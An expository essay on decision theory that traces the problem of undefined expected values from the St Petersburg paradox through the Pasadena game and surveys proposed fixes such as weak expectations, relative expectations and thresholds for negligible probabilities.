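# Hájek's "Unexpected Expectations" and decisions with no defined expected value

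## From the St Petersburg game to the Pasadena game, 1713 to 2008

Expected value theory is the standard account in philosophy and economics of how to choose between options with uncertain results. It ranks options by their expected value, which is the sum of an option's possible values, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket with a 1/4 chance of winning 100 and a 3/4 chance of losing 20 has an expected value of 1/4 × 100 − 3/4 × 20 = 10, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than 10.

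An expected value is calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. With finitely many outcomes this sum always has a total, but with infinitely many it may not. In *Vexing expectations* (2004), Nover and Hájek described the Pasadena game, a coin-tossing game that has no expected value even though every payoff is finite and the player knows every probability. Philosophers have argued ever since over what the game is worth, or whether it is worth anything definite. Alan Hájek's 2014 paper "Unexpected Expectations" is part of that argument. The Pasadena game descends from the much older St Petersburg game, which poses a different problem.

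### An infinite price

In September 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to a colleague, Pierre Rémond de Montmort, about a game in which A rolls a die until a six comes up and pays B a prize that doubles with every roll. Montmort answered that such problems "have no difficulty" but did not calculate B's expected winnings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the sum has no finite total, since each term is larger than the one before. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a treatment of the problem in the papers of the Imperial Academy in St Petersburg, and the game was named after the city.

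In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until the first heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n. The probability of a first heads on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8, and so on). There are infinitely many possible outcomes, so the expected value is infinite. A player who goes by expected value should therefore pay any finite price for one game, although the game pays 4 or less three times out of four.

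Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both replied that we should count how much money matters to the player, since a second ten million is worth less to its owner than the first. Cramer calculated that if the value of money grows only as its square root, his version of the game is worth about 2.9 coins. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the paradox returns if the prizes are raised enough to make up for the declining value of extra money. Modern authors state the prizes directly in units of utility, which measure how much the outcome matters to the player. All the payoffs below are in these units.

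An infinite expected value is strange, but it is still an answer, and it puts the St Petersburg game above every fixed price. *Perplexing expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2006) gives a respectable argument for ranking the game there, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Suppose the house calls the game off and pays nothing if ten tosses bring no heads. This shortened game has an expected value of 10. The full game pays just as much if heads comes within ten tosses and more if it comes later, so it must be worth at least 10. The same reasoning applies to games that stop after eleven tosses, or a thousand, so the full game must be worth more than any finite price. The argument relies on dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is better in every state (here, every way the tosses may fall). It uses a slightly stronger form of the principle, which allows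 ties in some states. Dominance will be important later because it requires no sums.

### Sums that depend on their order

Finitely many numbers add up to the same total in any order. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) state in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* that infinitely many numbers do so if and only if the positive terms alone or the negative terms alone have a finite total. The overall total may still be infinite. In one of their examples, the positive terms 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on add up to 4/3, and the negative terms −1/2, −1/8, −1/32 and so on add up to −2/3, so the total is 2/3 in any order. The St Petersburg game also meets the condition because it has no negative terms, and its total is infinite in every order.

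If the probability-weighted gains and losses both add up to infinity, the expected value is undefined, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. The Pasadena game is an example. As in the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
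|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The 2^n in the payoff cancels the 1/2^n in the probability and leaves 1/n, with a sign that flips at each toss. So the sum to work out is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

The sum of the positive terms, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grows without bound, though very slowly, and the sum of the negative terms does the same in the negative direction.

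Adding the terms in the order of the tosses reveals no problem. The running totals are 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, 0.78 and so on, and they converge to log 2 (the natural logarithm), about 0.69. The limit is log 2 because integrating both sides of 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − x³ + … from 0 to 1 gives log 2 on the left and the series on the right.

Now take the same terms, but two positive ones for each negative one:

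(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + …

Every term of the original turns up exactly once, and nothing else does. After the first bracket the running total is 0.83, after the second 0.93, after the third 0.96, and it goes on to 1.5 log 2, about 1.04. A short calculation confirms the figure. Write out the original series, and underneath it write half of that series, spaced out with zeros:

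1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + …

0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + …

The first line sums to log 2, and the second line sums to half of log 2. Adding them column by column gives 1 + 0 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 0 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, which is the rearranged series. A rearrangement with one positive term for every two negative ones would sum to half of log 2, about 0.35.

A series like this is conditionally convergent. It has a finite total in its given order, but by Riemann's rearrangement theorem it can be reordered to give any other total. To reach 100, for example, we take positive terms until the running total passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below 100, and keep alternating. The total can always cross 100 again because the positive and negative terms each have an infinite sum, and the overshoots shrink to zero because the terms do. The same method works for −100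 and, with small changes, for plus or minus infinity.

Mathematicians have long known this, and they deal with it by keeping the terms of a series in a fixed order. But a gamble's outcomes have no inherent order. Nover and Hájek illustrate this with a stack of cards, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces. Each card lists what the player gets if the first heads comes on a particular toss. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the game stays the same, because the same conditions lead to the same payoffs, but adding up the terms in the new order may give a different total.

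The sequence of tosses is a weak reason to treat one ordering of the payoffs as natural, because the tosses are only a device for producing the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A dart thrown at a line would work equally well, with half the line assigned to the first payoff, a quarter to the second, and so on, and these stretches could be laid out in any order. It is hard to believe that the game's worth to the player depends on the choice between coin and dart, or on where along the line the stretches lie.

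### The complaint, and the game next door

This led Nover and Hájek to complain that decision theory as a whole "goes silent when we want it to speak". They grant that, formally, the expectation does not exist, but they deny that this settles the matter. A player offered the Pasadena game still has to accept or refuse it, and knows all the odds and stakes.

Their case is strongest when the Pasadena game is compared with a second game. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with 1 added to every payoff, so its first five payoffs are 3, −1, 11/3, −3 and 37/5. The Altadena player ends up better off by 1 however the coin lands, so by dominance Altadena is plainly the better game. Comparing expected values cannot produce this ranking, because the added units leave both the positive and the negative part of the sum infinite, and so neither game has an expected value.

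Expected values fail in much the same way if one adds 1 to every payoff of the St Petersburg game. The new game is obviously better, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both have an infinite expected value, so expected value ranks them equally. The St Petersburg game does at least rank above every fixed price, because its shortened versions have expected values of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the full game dominates each of them. Shortened versions of the Pasadena game have expected values that fluctuate around 0.69, and the full game does not dominate any of them, since the tosses left out always include losses as well as gains. The argument that gave the St Petersburg game its infinite price therefore does not apply to the Pasadena game.

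The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game on the grounds that anyone who offers it is lying, because no bank is large enough to cover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hájek and Michael Smithson (2012) with the reply that the player need not believe the offer. Imagine someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food who gives a one-in-a-trillion chance that ordering pizza leads to a round of the Pasadena game. The positive and negative parts of that game's expected value are both infinite, and one trillionth of each is still infinite, so ordering pizza has no expected value either. Denying that the game is realistic does not help unless one gives it a probability of exactly zero.

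Nover and Hájek also reject two restrictions that would exclude the game: limiting decision theory to finitely many states, and requiring utilities to be bounded. Either would remove the problem. With bounded utilities, for example, no outcome can be better than some amount M or worse than −M, so the absolute values of the terms add up to at most M and every order gives the same total. Sprenger and Heesen (2011), in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, later defended a bound, but conceded that it seems to miss the gist of the original puzzle, in which the payoffs were already utilities. Whether there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be is a question about value, and simplifying the arithmetic is a poor reason to accept one.

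### Two early replies

Mark Colyvan argued in 2006 that the decision whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed, and that decision theorists should use other rules, including dominance, alongside expected value. Dominance ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, but it does not go far beyond that. If the Altadena game paid 1 less than the Pasadena game, instead of 1 more, when the first heads falls on toss 100, it would still be better in every other state. The exception has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, yet dominance would no longer apply. Hájek and Nover rebutted the charge that the problem is ill-posed, though they welcomed the use of several rules and hoped that someone would unify them. They also located the gap more precisely than they had before. Decision theorists derive the rule of maximising expected value from axioms about preference, and the current axioms leave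 the value of the Pasadena game open, though further axioms might settle it.

Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, took almost the opposite view. He held that the theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the Pasadena game, rather than none, because it is sensitive to order, as he thought it should be.

Part of this disagreement is about what an expected value is. If it is the total of a series, meaning a list in a definite order, Baker is right that there are many verdicts, one for each list. If it is the total of a set of terms, as Vallentyne and Lauwers treat it, there is a verdict only when all the orders agree, so here there is none. The second reading fits gambles better. Two people who write down the same odds and payoffs in different orders have described one gamble, and a theory that gives it two values depends on how the gamble was written down. Baker's more lasting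 contribution was a new case, the alternating St Petersburg game, in which the prizes of the old game switch between gains and losses. The terms then alternate between 1 and −1, and the running total keeps switching between two values. Fixing the order, which would have given the Pasadena game a value of 0.69, therefore doesn't give this game one.

### Fine's proof and the call for new axioms

In 2008 Terrence Fine proved, according to Hájek and Nover's *Complex Expectations* (2008), that any finite valuations of the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with the standard axioms. A player could value the Pasadena game at a million, the Altadena game at 3 and the St Petersburg game at minus 7 without violating these axioms.

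This is possible because such axioms constrain preferences mainly through mixing. If one gamble is better than another, then a coin flip between the first and any third gamble must be better than a coin flip between the second and that third gamble. Anyone who obeys this rule and a few other axioms must rank gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected value. But no finite number of mixing steps can produce the Pasadena game from such gambles, or turn it into the Altadena game, so the value of each game can be set freely. The mixing rule involves no state-by-state comparison of gambles, which is the only comparison that makes the Altadena game obviously better.

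Hájek and Nover took the proof as a reductio of the standard theory, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an absurdity from it, rather than as a solution. The word is a little strong, since the axioms permit the absurd ranking but do not require it. Still, many decision theorists offer these axioms as a full account of rational preference. On that reading, someone who prefers the Pasadena game to the Altadena game makes no mistake, even though they turn down a certain improvement of 1. The St Petersburg valuations are no better, since a price of 3 for the full game puts it below its ten-toss version, which is worth 10 and never pays more than the full game. So Hájek and Nover asked for new axioms. In *Strong and weak expectations*, published in the same issue of *Mind*, Easwaran (2008) also started from Fine's result, but looked for the missing constraint in the average payoff of many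 repeated plays.

Goodsell (2025) gave an answer in the form they had asked for. *Symmetries of Value* replaces one of the classical axioms with stochastic dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of exceeding each level of value, and a better chance of exceeding some level. Stochastic dominance alone ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game. Goodsell then adds two symmetry principles. The ranking of gambles should stay the same when the values of all outcomes are shifted or stretched alike, and it should reverse when good and bad are swapped. Together these give the Pasadena game a value of exactly log 2.

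The symmetry principles even give a value to Baker's alternating game, in the version that starts with a loss of 2. Call that value v. Half the time the first toss is heads and the player gets −2. The other half of the time the player faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2, which by symmetry is worth −2v. So v is half of −2 plus half of −2v, or −1 − v, which makes v equal to −1/2. Goodsell also proves that the symmetry principles are consistent. The approach assumes that any two gambles are comparable, so that one is better or they are equally good. Someone who suspects that there is no fact about how the Pasadena game compares with a sure gain of 0.5 will want to reject that axiom.

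## Weak and relative expectations, 2008 to 2016

### The average of many plays

Casinos use expected value because the average result over thousands of plays of the same game comes close to it. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Kenny Easwaran suggested that the average payoff of many plays might determine what a single play is worth, even when the game has no expected value.

The strong and weak laws of large numbers both describe such averages. Suppose someone plays a gamble with an expected value of 10 repeatedly and independently, and keeps a running average. By the strong law, the running average converges to 10 with probability 1, so for any margin we pick, it eventually stays within that margin of 10 for good. By the weak law, the probability that the average of n plays lies within the margin approaches 1 as n grows. This condition alone would allow the average to stray far from 10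 infinitely often, as long as it is unlikely to do so at any particular late play.

Easwaran used each law as a definition. A game has a strong expectation of v if its running average converges to v with probability 1. It has a weak expectation of v if, for any margin around v, the probability that the average of n plays falls within that margin approaches 1 as n grows. Strong expectations don't help with the Pasadena game because, as Vallentyne and Lauwers explain, a game has a finite strong expectation exactly when it has a finite expected value. Weak expectations equal expected values whenever those are finite, but some games have a weak expectation and no expected value.

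To have a finite weak expectation, a game must meet two conditions, which Vallentyne and Lauwers take from standard probability textbooks. X stands for the payoff of one play.

- **Thin tails.** Pr(|X| > x) is the probability of winning or losing more than x. Multiplied by x, it must tend to zero as x grows.
- **Converging truncations.** Set every payoff larger in size than n to zero and take the expected value of what is left. As n grows, these truncated expected values must approach a limit, which is then the weak expectation.

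The Pasadena game meets both conditions. Its payoffs have the size 2^n/n, and from n = 2 on, a player wins or loses more than that only if the first n tosses are all tails, which has a probability of 1/2^n. So at x = 2^n/n the product is 2^n/n × 1/2^n = 1/n, which tends to zero. Between one payoff and the next, the product rises because x increases while the probability stays the same, but it stays below 2/(n + 1), so it still tends to zero. In the St Petersburg game the product is 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 at every payoff, so it doesn't tend to zero and the tails are too thick.

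The Pasadena payoffs never get smaller in size from one toss to the next, so raising the truncation cutoff adds the terms 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on in the order of the tosses. The truncated expected values therefore converge to log 2, about 0.69. Every play of the Altadena game pays 1 more, so its averages are all higher by 1 and its weak expectation is 1 + log 2, which ranks the two games correctly. Truncation also provides a reason for adding the terms in one particular order, which Nover and Hájek had said was missing, because the cutoff sorts the payoffs by size regardless of the order in which they are listed.

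Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that Hájek and Smithson's pizza problem also disappears. A one-in-a-trillion chance of playing a game worth 0.69 adds almost nothing to the value of a pizza.

### Why should the long run bind a single play?

Someone who plays the Pasadena game a very large number of times will almost certainly end up behind if they pay slightly more than its weak expectation, log 2, per game, and ahead if they pay slightly less. Easwaran therefore argued, in a passage that Sprenger and Heesen quote, that the player should treat the weak expectation as "the guide to an individual play as well".

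However, Easwaran also proved that, with probability 1, the running average of the Pasadena game will at some point exceed any given number and at some point fall below any given number. If play number n pays more than n, that play alone adds more than 1 to the average. The chance of this shrinks as n grows, but so slowly that such plays keep occurring indefinitely. They are still so rare that the chance of at least one play between the millionth and the trillionth winning or losing more than its own number is only about 44 per cent.

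So the betting argument requires the player to choose the number of plays beforehand. A player who can stop at any time could pay 100 a game and still, with probability 1, be ahead at some point.

Sprenger and Heesen think the argument fails even when the number of plays is fixed. The player who pays too much will *almost* certainly end up behind, but the argument works only if the player may ignore the remaining outcomes, which have some small probability ε. People ignore a small chance of being killed when they cross the street or board aeroplanes, but in this game the expected value depends on which unlikely outcomes the player ignores. For any fixed number of plays, there is a level so low that the average payoff has less than an ε chance of falling below it. If the player may ignore anything with a probability below ε, the player can ignore all the averages below that level. Losses are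 then limited while gains are not, and the expected value is infinite. If the player ignores the very best averages instead, the expected value is minus infinity, and other choices give values in between. This is possible because the average of n Pasadena games, like a single game, has no expected value, however large n is.

Sprenger and Heesen argue that the natural reply, to ignore equal shares at the top and the bottom, begs the question. They see no more reason to favour one way of ignoring outcomes than to favour one order of adding up the terms.

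The average of a fixed, very large number of plays will still probably be close to 0.69, whatever anyone chooses to ignore. The objection undermines the step from "this price will very probably lose money" to "this price is too high". Someone who cares about improbable outcomes in proportion to their size, as expected value theory requires, has no reason to take that step. Vallentyne and Lauwers, who did most to extend Easwaran's idea, disagree about the rule. According to a note in their paper, Vallentyne finds it compelling, while Lauwers accepts it only for single-stage lotteries.

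Sprenger and Heesen do find a use for weak expectations, provided that utility has an upper and a lower limit. They treat the payoffs as money and imagine people who value money differently, but whose utility always rises continuously with it. Each person puts a price on a single payment equal to the average payoff of n Pasadena games. As n grows, everyone's price approaches log 2. For the Altadena game, it approaches 1 + log 2.

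The theorem holds because, for large n, the average is very probably close to log 2, and its utility is then close to the utility of log 2. Other averages are improbable and, because utility is bounded, have little effect on expected utility. If utilities run from −1 to 1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an average far from log 2 shifts the expected utility by at most 0.002. The theorem covers only the averaged game, so the same people may still disagree about the price of one play. It explains why 0.69 seems like the right answer, but only by assuming the bound on utility that Nover and Hájek had refused to assume.

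In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) also addresses the single play, using a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. Nobody, on this view, should price single plays by it without further information. One could say something similar about ordinary expected values. A ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning two billion has an expected value of 2, though nearly everyone who buys one gets nothing. But the axioms of preference also support using ordinary expected values. They leave the value of the Pasadena game open, so the argument for using its weak expectation has to rest entirely on the long run.

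### Games with no weak expectation, or an odd one

Even those who accept the rule will find games to which it assigns no value. One is a St Petersburg game with mirrored losses, which pays 4 or −4 with a probability of 1/4 each, 8 or −8 with a probability of 1/8 each, and so on. Every truncated expected value is 0 because the gains and losses cancel. But x × Pr(|X| > x) equals 2 at every positive payoff x, so the tails are too thick and the game has no weak expectation. Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, proved that some gambles much like the Pasadena game also lack one.

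A game with thin tails can also lack a weak expectation because its truncated expected values never converge. Vallentyne and Lauwers build one by keeping the sizes of the Pasadena payoffs and changing their signs. Each payoff has the same sign as the one before it, unless that would push the truncated expected value above 1 or below 0, in which case the sign changes. The payoffs begin 2, −2, −8/3, 4, 32/5, and the truncated expected values keep moving back and forth between 0 and 1. Vallentyne and Lauwers assign this game the interval from 0 to 1 instead of a single value. The average of many plays is almost certain to lie in that interval or very near it, so they judge the game to be worth at least 0 and at most 1.

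Their strangest example is the Pasadena game with every win raised by 1 per cent and every loss unchanged. Its weak expectation is infinite. The extra winnings add 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) to the expectation. This total grows without limit, but it reaches 1 only if we include games in which the first heads comes after more than 10^86 tosses. Anyone who doubts that such outcomes should matter will find it hard to believe that raising the wins by 1 per cent turns a game worth 0.69 into one worth more than any finite amount.

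### Comparing games by their differences

Colyvan developed his earlier appeal to dominance into a general rule in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). To compare two games without first valuing each one, we subtract one game's payoff from the other's in each state, multiply each difference by the probability of the state, and add up the results. The total is the relative expectation of one game over the other. When both games have finite expected values, it equals the difference between those values.

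For the Altadena and Pasadena games, the difference is 1 in every state, so the relative expectation is 1. The infinite positive and negative parts cancel before the sum is taken. The rule also works with the single exception on toss 100 that defeats dominance, because that exception lowers the relative expectation only from 1 to 1 − 2/2^100.

Vallentyne and Lauwers give the example of a variant of the St Petersburg game that pays 0.2 less than the original if the first toss lands heads and 1 more otherwise.

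| First heads on toss | Probability | St Petersburg | Variant | Difference | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 or later | 1/8 | 2^n | 2^n + 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

The last column adds up to 0.4, so the variant is better by 0.4. According to Vallentyne and Lauwers, this means that the variant is exactly as good as a St Petersburg game with 0.4 added to every payoff, and that a player should be willing to pay up to 0.4 to swap to the variant. The claim may sound confused, since both games are infinitely valuable and infinity plus 0.4 is still infinity, but they reply that it involves no such sum.

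Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* (2019) sets out three weaknesses of Colyvan's rule. One appears when separate coins decide the Altadena and Pasadena games, so that a state is a pair of results, one for each coin. A huge win in one game can then coincide with a small loss in the other, and the differences again have infinite positive and negative parts. Yet it is hard to see why using a second coin should make the Altadena game less clearly better.

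The rule also requires each state to have the same probability whichever option the player takes. In Meacham's example, a player can bet either 2 or 1, at even odds, that a coin will land tails. If the player bets 2, a friend tosses a coin with a 2/3 chance of tails. If the player bets 1, the coin is fair. The bets have expected values of 2/3 and 0, so ordinary expected value theory ranks the larger bet higher. Colyvan's rule can't compare them because tails doesn't have the same probability under both bets.

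The rule still cannot compare the Pasadena game with not playing. Not playing always pays 0, and subtracting 0 from every payoff leaves the game unchanged, so its expected value remains undefined.

### Matching outcomes by rank

Colyvan and Hájek (2016), in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, suggested pairing states that have the same probability, even if they belong to different coins or dice. Meacham objected that a slight bias in one of the coins would break the pairing, and proposed ignoring the states and comparing outcomes by rank. This method arranges each game's outcomes from worst to best along a line of length 1, giving each outcome a length equal to its probability. It then compares the two games at each point along the line, so the median outcome of one is compared with the median outcome of the other, and likewise for every other quantile. Wilkinson writes this as a formula in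 *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026). If v_A(p) is the value found a fraction p of the way along A's line, the relative expectation of A over B is the integral of v_A(p) − v_B(p) from p = 0 to p = 1.

With separate coins, the Altadena game is now ahead by 1 at every point of the line, so the relative expectation is 1 again. For the two bets, the relative expectation now equals the difference in expected value, 2/3. On the first third of the line, the big bet loses 2 and the small one loses 1, a difference of −1. From 1/3 to 1/2, the big bet wins 2 and the small one loses 1, a difference of 3. On the last half, they win 2 and 1, a difference of 1. Weighted by length, these differences add up to −1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2/3.

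Meacham acknowledges a problem with ignoring the states. Suppose that after a St Petersburg game the player must bet the whole prize on one more fair toss, double or nothing. The player now gets 0 with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on, while the plain St Petersburg game pays 2, 4, 8 and so on with the same probabilities. By rank, the plain game pays 2 more on half of the line and the same on the rest, so it is better by 1, and the extra bet seems to cost the player 1. But the bet has an expected value equal to the prize staked, so its expected cost is zero however the first game turns out.

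If heads doubles the prize in one such game and tails doubles it in another, the two games together always pay exactly twice the plain prize, yet each is worth 1 less than the plain game. Meacham accepts this as a peculiarity of infinite cases, because he holds that only the probabilities and values of the outcomes can matter to a rational choice. Vallentyne and Lauwers think the states matter too. They conclude that neither of the two games is better and that they aren't equally good, even though they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

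Matching by rank still does not help with the choice between the Pasadena game and a sure 0. The difference at every point of the line is a Pasadena payoff, so the integral is undefined. Colyvan, Hájek and Meacham were prepared to accept that relative expectations do not resolve this choice, since it isn't obvious how good such a peculiar game is. Wilkinson does not accept this, because the same problem arises in decisions about human extinction.

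### Combining the two ideas

Vallentyne and Lauwers fill this gap by changing one step in Colyvan's rule. They subtract the payoffs state by state, as he does, but then take the weak expectation of the differences instead of their expected value. Their example adds each Pasadena payoff to the St Petersburg payoff for the same toss, which gives a game that pays 4, 2, 32/3, 12 and so on. Weak expectations alone don't show how much better this game is than the plain St Petersburg game, because both games have an infinite one. Colyvan's rule doesn't either, because the difference between the games is the Pasadena game, which has no expected value. Under the combined rule, the new game is better by log 2.

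If we add that an option paying 0 in every state is worth 0, the combined rule also ranks the Pasadena game above not playing, by log 2. It can also compare the Altadena and Pasadena games when they use separate coins. The average of many Altadena games is very likely to be near 1.69 and the average of many Pasadena games near 0.69, so the average difference is very likely to be near 1. But the rule still cannot compare two St Petersburg games with separate coins, one of which pays 1 extra, because the tails of the difference are too thick for a weak expectation. Matching by rank gives the obvious answer of 1.

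Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively suggest that their rule, once extended to intervals, captures every comparison, so that options it doesn't rank have no ranking. But the rule has the same problem as weak expectations. Anyone persuaded by Sprenger and Heesen that the long run cannot determine the price of a single Pasadena game has no better reason to let it determine the price of a difference between two games.

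Bartha argued that the Pasadena game's lack of a defined value makes decision theory inapplicable in cases where the right choice is obvious. He replaced values with relative utilities, which allow comparisons among gambles that have no well-defined value. Meacham, citing Colyvan and Hájek, notes that this approach needs substantive assumptions about the player's preferences, as well as the probabilities and payoffs, to produce a recommendation. That is a serious limit for someone who wants to know whether to prefer the Pasadena game to nothing. Colyvan and Hájek concluded in 2016 that relative expectations and relative utilities each go some way towards solving the problems, but that neither solves all of them.

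## Hájek's 2014 paper and the dispute over small probabilities

Ten years after Nover and Hájek described the Pasadena game, *Mind* published four papers on the problem in a single issue. Jeremy Gwiazda's *Orderly Expectations* proposed a fixed order for adding up the terms, and Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* argued that a rational agent may leave sufficiently improbable outcomes out of the sum. Easwaran's *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* repaired Gwiazda's method. Hájek replied to Gwiazda and Smith in *Unexpected Expectations* (2014), calling both solutions revisionist. In it he discusses ways to supplement orthodox decision theory, simulations of infinite games, small probabilities, idealisation, tolerance in practical norms, and what decision theory is supposed to do.

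A supplement to expected value theory only adds verdicts where the theory gives none, while a revision also changes some of the theory's existing verdicts.

### Adding up the terms by size

Gwiazda argues that we should multiply each payoff by its probability and add the products in order of payoff size, smallest first, ignoring whether the payoffs are wins or losses, rather than in the order of the tosses. In the Pasadena game both orders give log 2. But suppose a dart replaces the coin, and the stretches of the line are laid out in the repeating order win, win, loss. Adding from left to right then gives 1.5 log 2, while adding by size still gives log 2.

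Easwaran found that Gwiazda's method gives no answer for many gambles that have an ordinary expected value. For example, a lottery that pays 1/2^n when the first heads comes on toss n of a fair coin has an expected value of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. But the lottery has no smallest payoff, so Gwiazda's method has no term to start adding from.

Easwaran's modification replaces the order with the rising cutoff used to define weak expectations. If the truncated expected values approach a limit, that limit is the gamble's principal value, a notion mathematicians already used for integrals. The principal value is 1/3 for the lottery above and log 2 for the Pasadena game.

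Some gambles with no weak expectation still have a principal value, because principal values do not require thin tails. For example, the St Petersburg game with mirrored losses (4 or −4, 8 or −8, and so on) has a principal value of 0.

Dropping that requirement creates a problem. Adding 1 to every payoff of the mirrored game makes it better in every state, with payoffs of 5 or −3, 9 or −7, 17 or −15, and so on. But each loss is then slightly smaller in size than the matching win, so a rising cutoff includes the loss before the win. A cutoff of 8, for example, includes the loss of 7 but not the win of 9. Each of these payoffs changes the sum by about 1, however large the payoff is, so the truncated expected value keeps moving between values near 0 and values near 1. The better game therefore has no principal value. Thin tails prevent this because the contribution of any single payoff near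 the cutoff shrinks to zero as the cutoff rises.

We cannot find out what the Pasadena game is worth by simulating it. The chance that even one of a million simulated plays goes past toss 30 is only about 1 in 1,000, so the results will almost certainly be the same as those of a game that stops after toss 30, which has an ordinary expected value of 0.68. The dispute is about how much the later tosses should count, and we cannot learn that from these results.

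A simulation could even mislead us about the game that Vallentyne and Lauwers made by raising every win by 1 per cent. That game has an infinite weak expectation, but over the first 30 tosses the higher wins add only about 0.02 to the expected value, too little to notice in the scatter of a million plays.

### Why an impossible game still matters

One objection is that these puzzles don't matter because nobody could ever run such a game. Jeffrey objected to the size of the bank it would need, and the economist Brito objected in 1975 that the tossing might take too long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects replies to both points. The bank never owes more than a finite amount, so it needs only a credible promise to raise that amount once the coin has landed. A single throw of a dart can replace the coin tosses. The prizes also need not be money. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1977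 that a lottery ticket might lead to religious, aesthetic or emotional experiences. The Pasadena game also needs a player who can lose any amount, which is easier to imagine with suffering than with money.

These replies make the game conceivable, though unlikely, and for Hájek that is enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said of imaginary cases like the St Petersburg game that "we should take it seriously and test our theories against it".

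Hájek and Smithson's pizza example shows that the problem spreads to real choices, so it matters even to someone who wants a theory only for those and may not be persuaded by the point above. A two-line proof covers every such case. Suppose an option leads to the Pasadena game with probability p greater than zero, and to anything else otherwise.

1. Its probability-weighted gains total at least p × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) = ∞, and its probability-weighted losses at least p × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …) = ∞.
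2. Its expected value would have to be ∞ − ∞, so it is undefined.

The option's other outcomes cannot change this, because gains only add to the first total and losses only add to the second.

The remaining way out is to give the game a probability of exactly zero. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, discuss a principle called regularity, which reserves probability zero for what is truly impossible. The principle has known exceptions. For instance, a radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but the probability that it does is zero because a total probability of one has to cover a continuum of instants. That reason doesn't apply to the claim that someone might run a Pasadena game. Even if our best physics rules the game out, that physics may be wrong.

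Hájek and Smithson suggested a solution in 2012. An agent's credence in playing the game (how likely the agent thinks it is) can be indeterminate, covering a range from zero to some small positive number. The positive upper bound keeps the agent open-minded, and the lower bound of zero lets the agent still choose what to have for dinner. According to Hájek and Jackson, Hájek had used a similar idea in 2000 against Pascal's Wager, the argument that any positive chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to wager on God. They also report a reply by Susanna Rinard, who argued that one can resist ranges that include zero for contingent matters. Anyone who accepts regularity has reason to say the same about the Pasadena game.

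The proposal has two further weaknesses. First, every credence in the range except zero leaves the pizza without an expected value, so the proposal needs an argument for basing the decision on zero alone. Second, the chance is sometimes known, and a range that includes zero would then misdescribe it. If the restaurant tosses 40 fair coins and starts a Pasadena game when all of them land heads, for example, the chance is 1/2^40, or about one in a trillion.

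### Smith's threshold

Smith's solution works even when the odds are known. His principle of rationally negligible probabilities holds that for every lottery in every decision, the agent need not consider outcomes whose probability is below some positive threshold. Only finitely many outcomes can meet any such threshold. For example, at most 1,000 outcomes can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. Smith then raises the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to 1 again, and the expected value always exists.

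Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the idea of ignoring small probabilities to Nicolaus Bernoulli. The French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Condorcet reached 1 in 144,768 by similar reasoning. In 2019, Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. The table shows the results for the two games under each threshold if the ignored probability is shared among the remaining outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

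| Threshold | Last toss counted | St Petersburg game | Pasadena game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 13 | 0.73 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 17 | 17 | 0.72 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | 50 | 0.68 |

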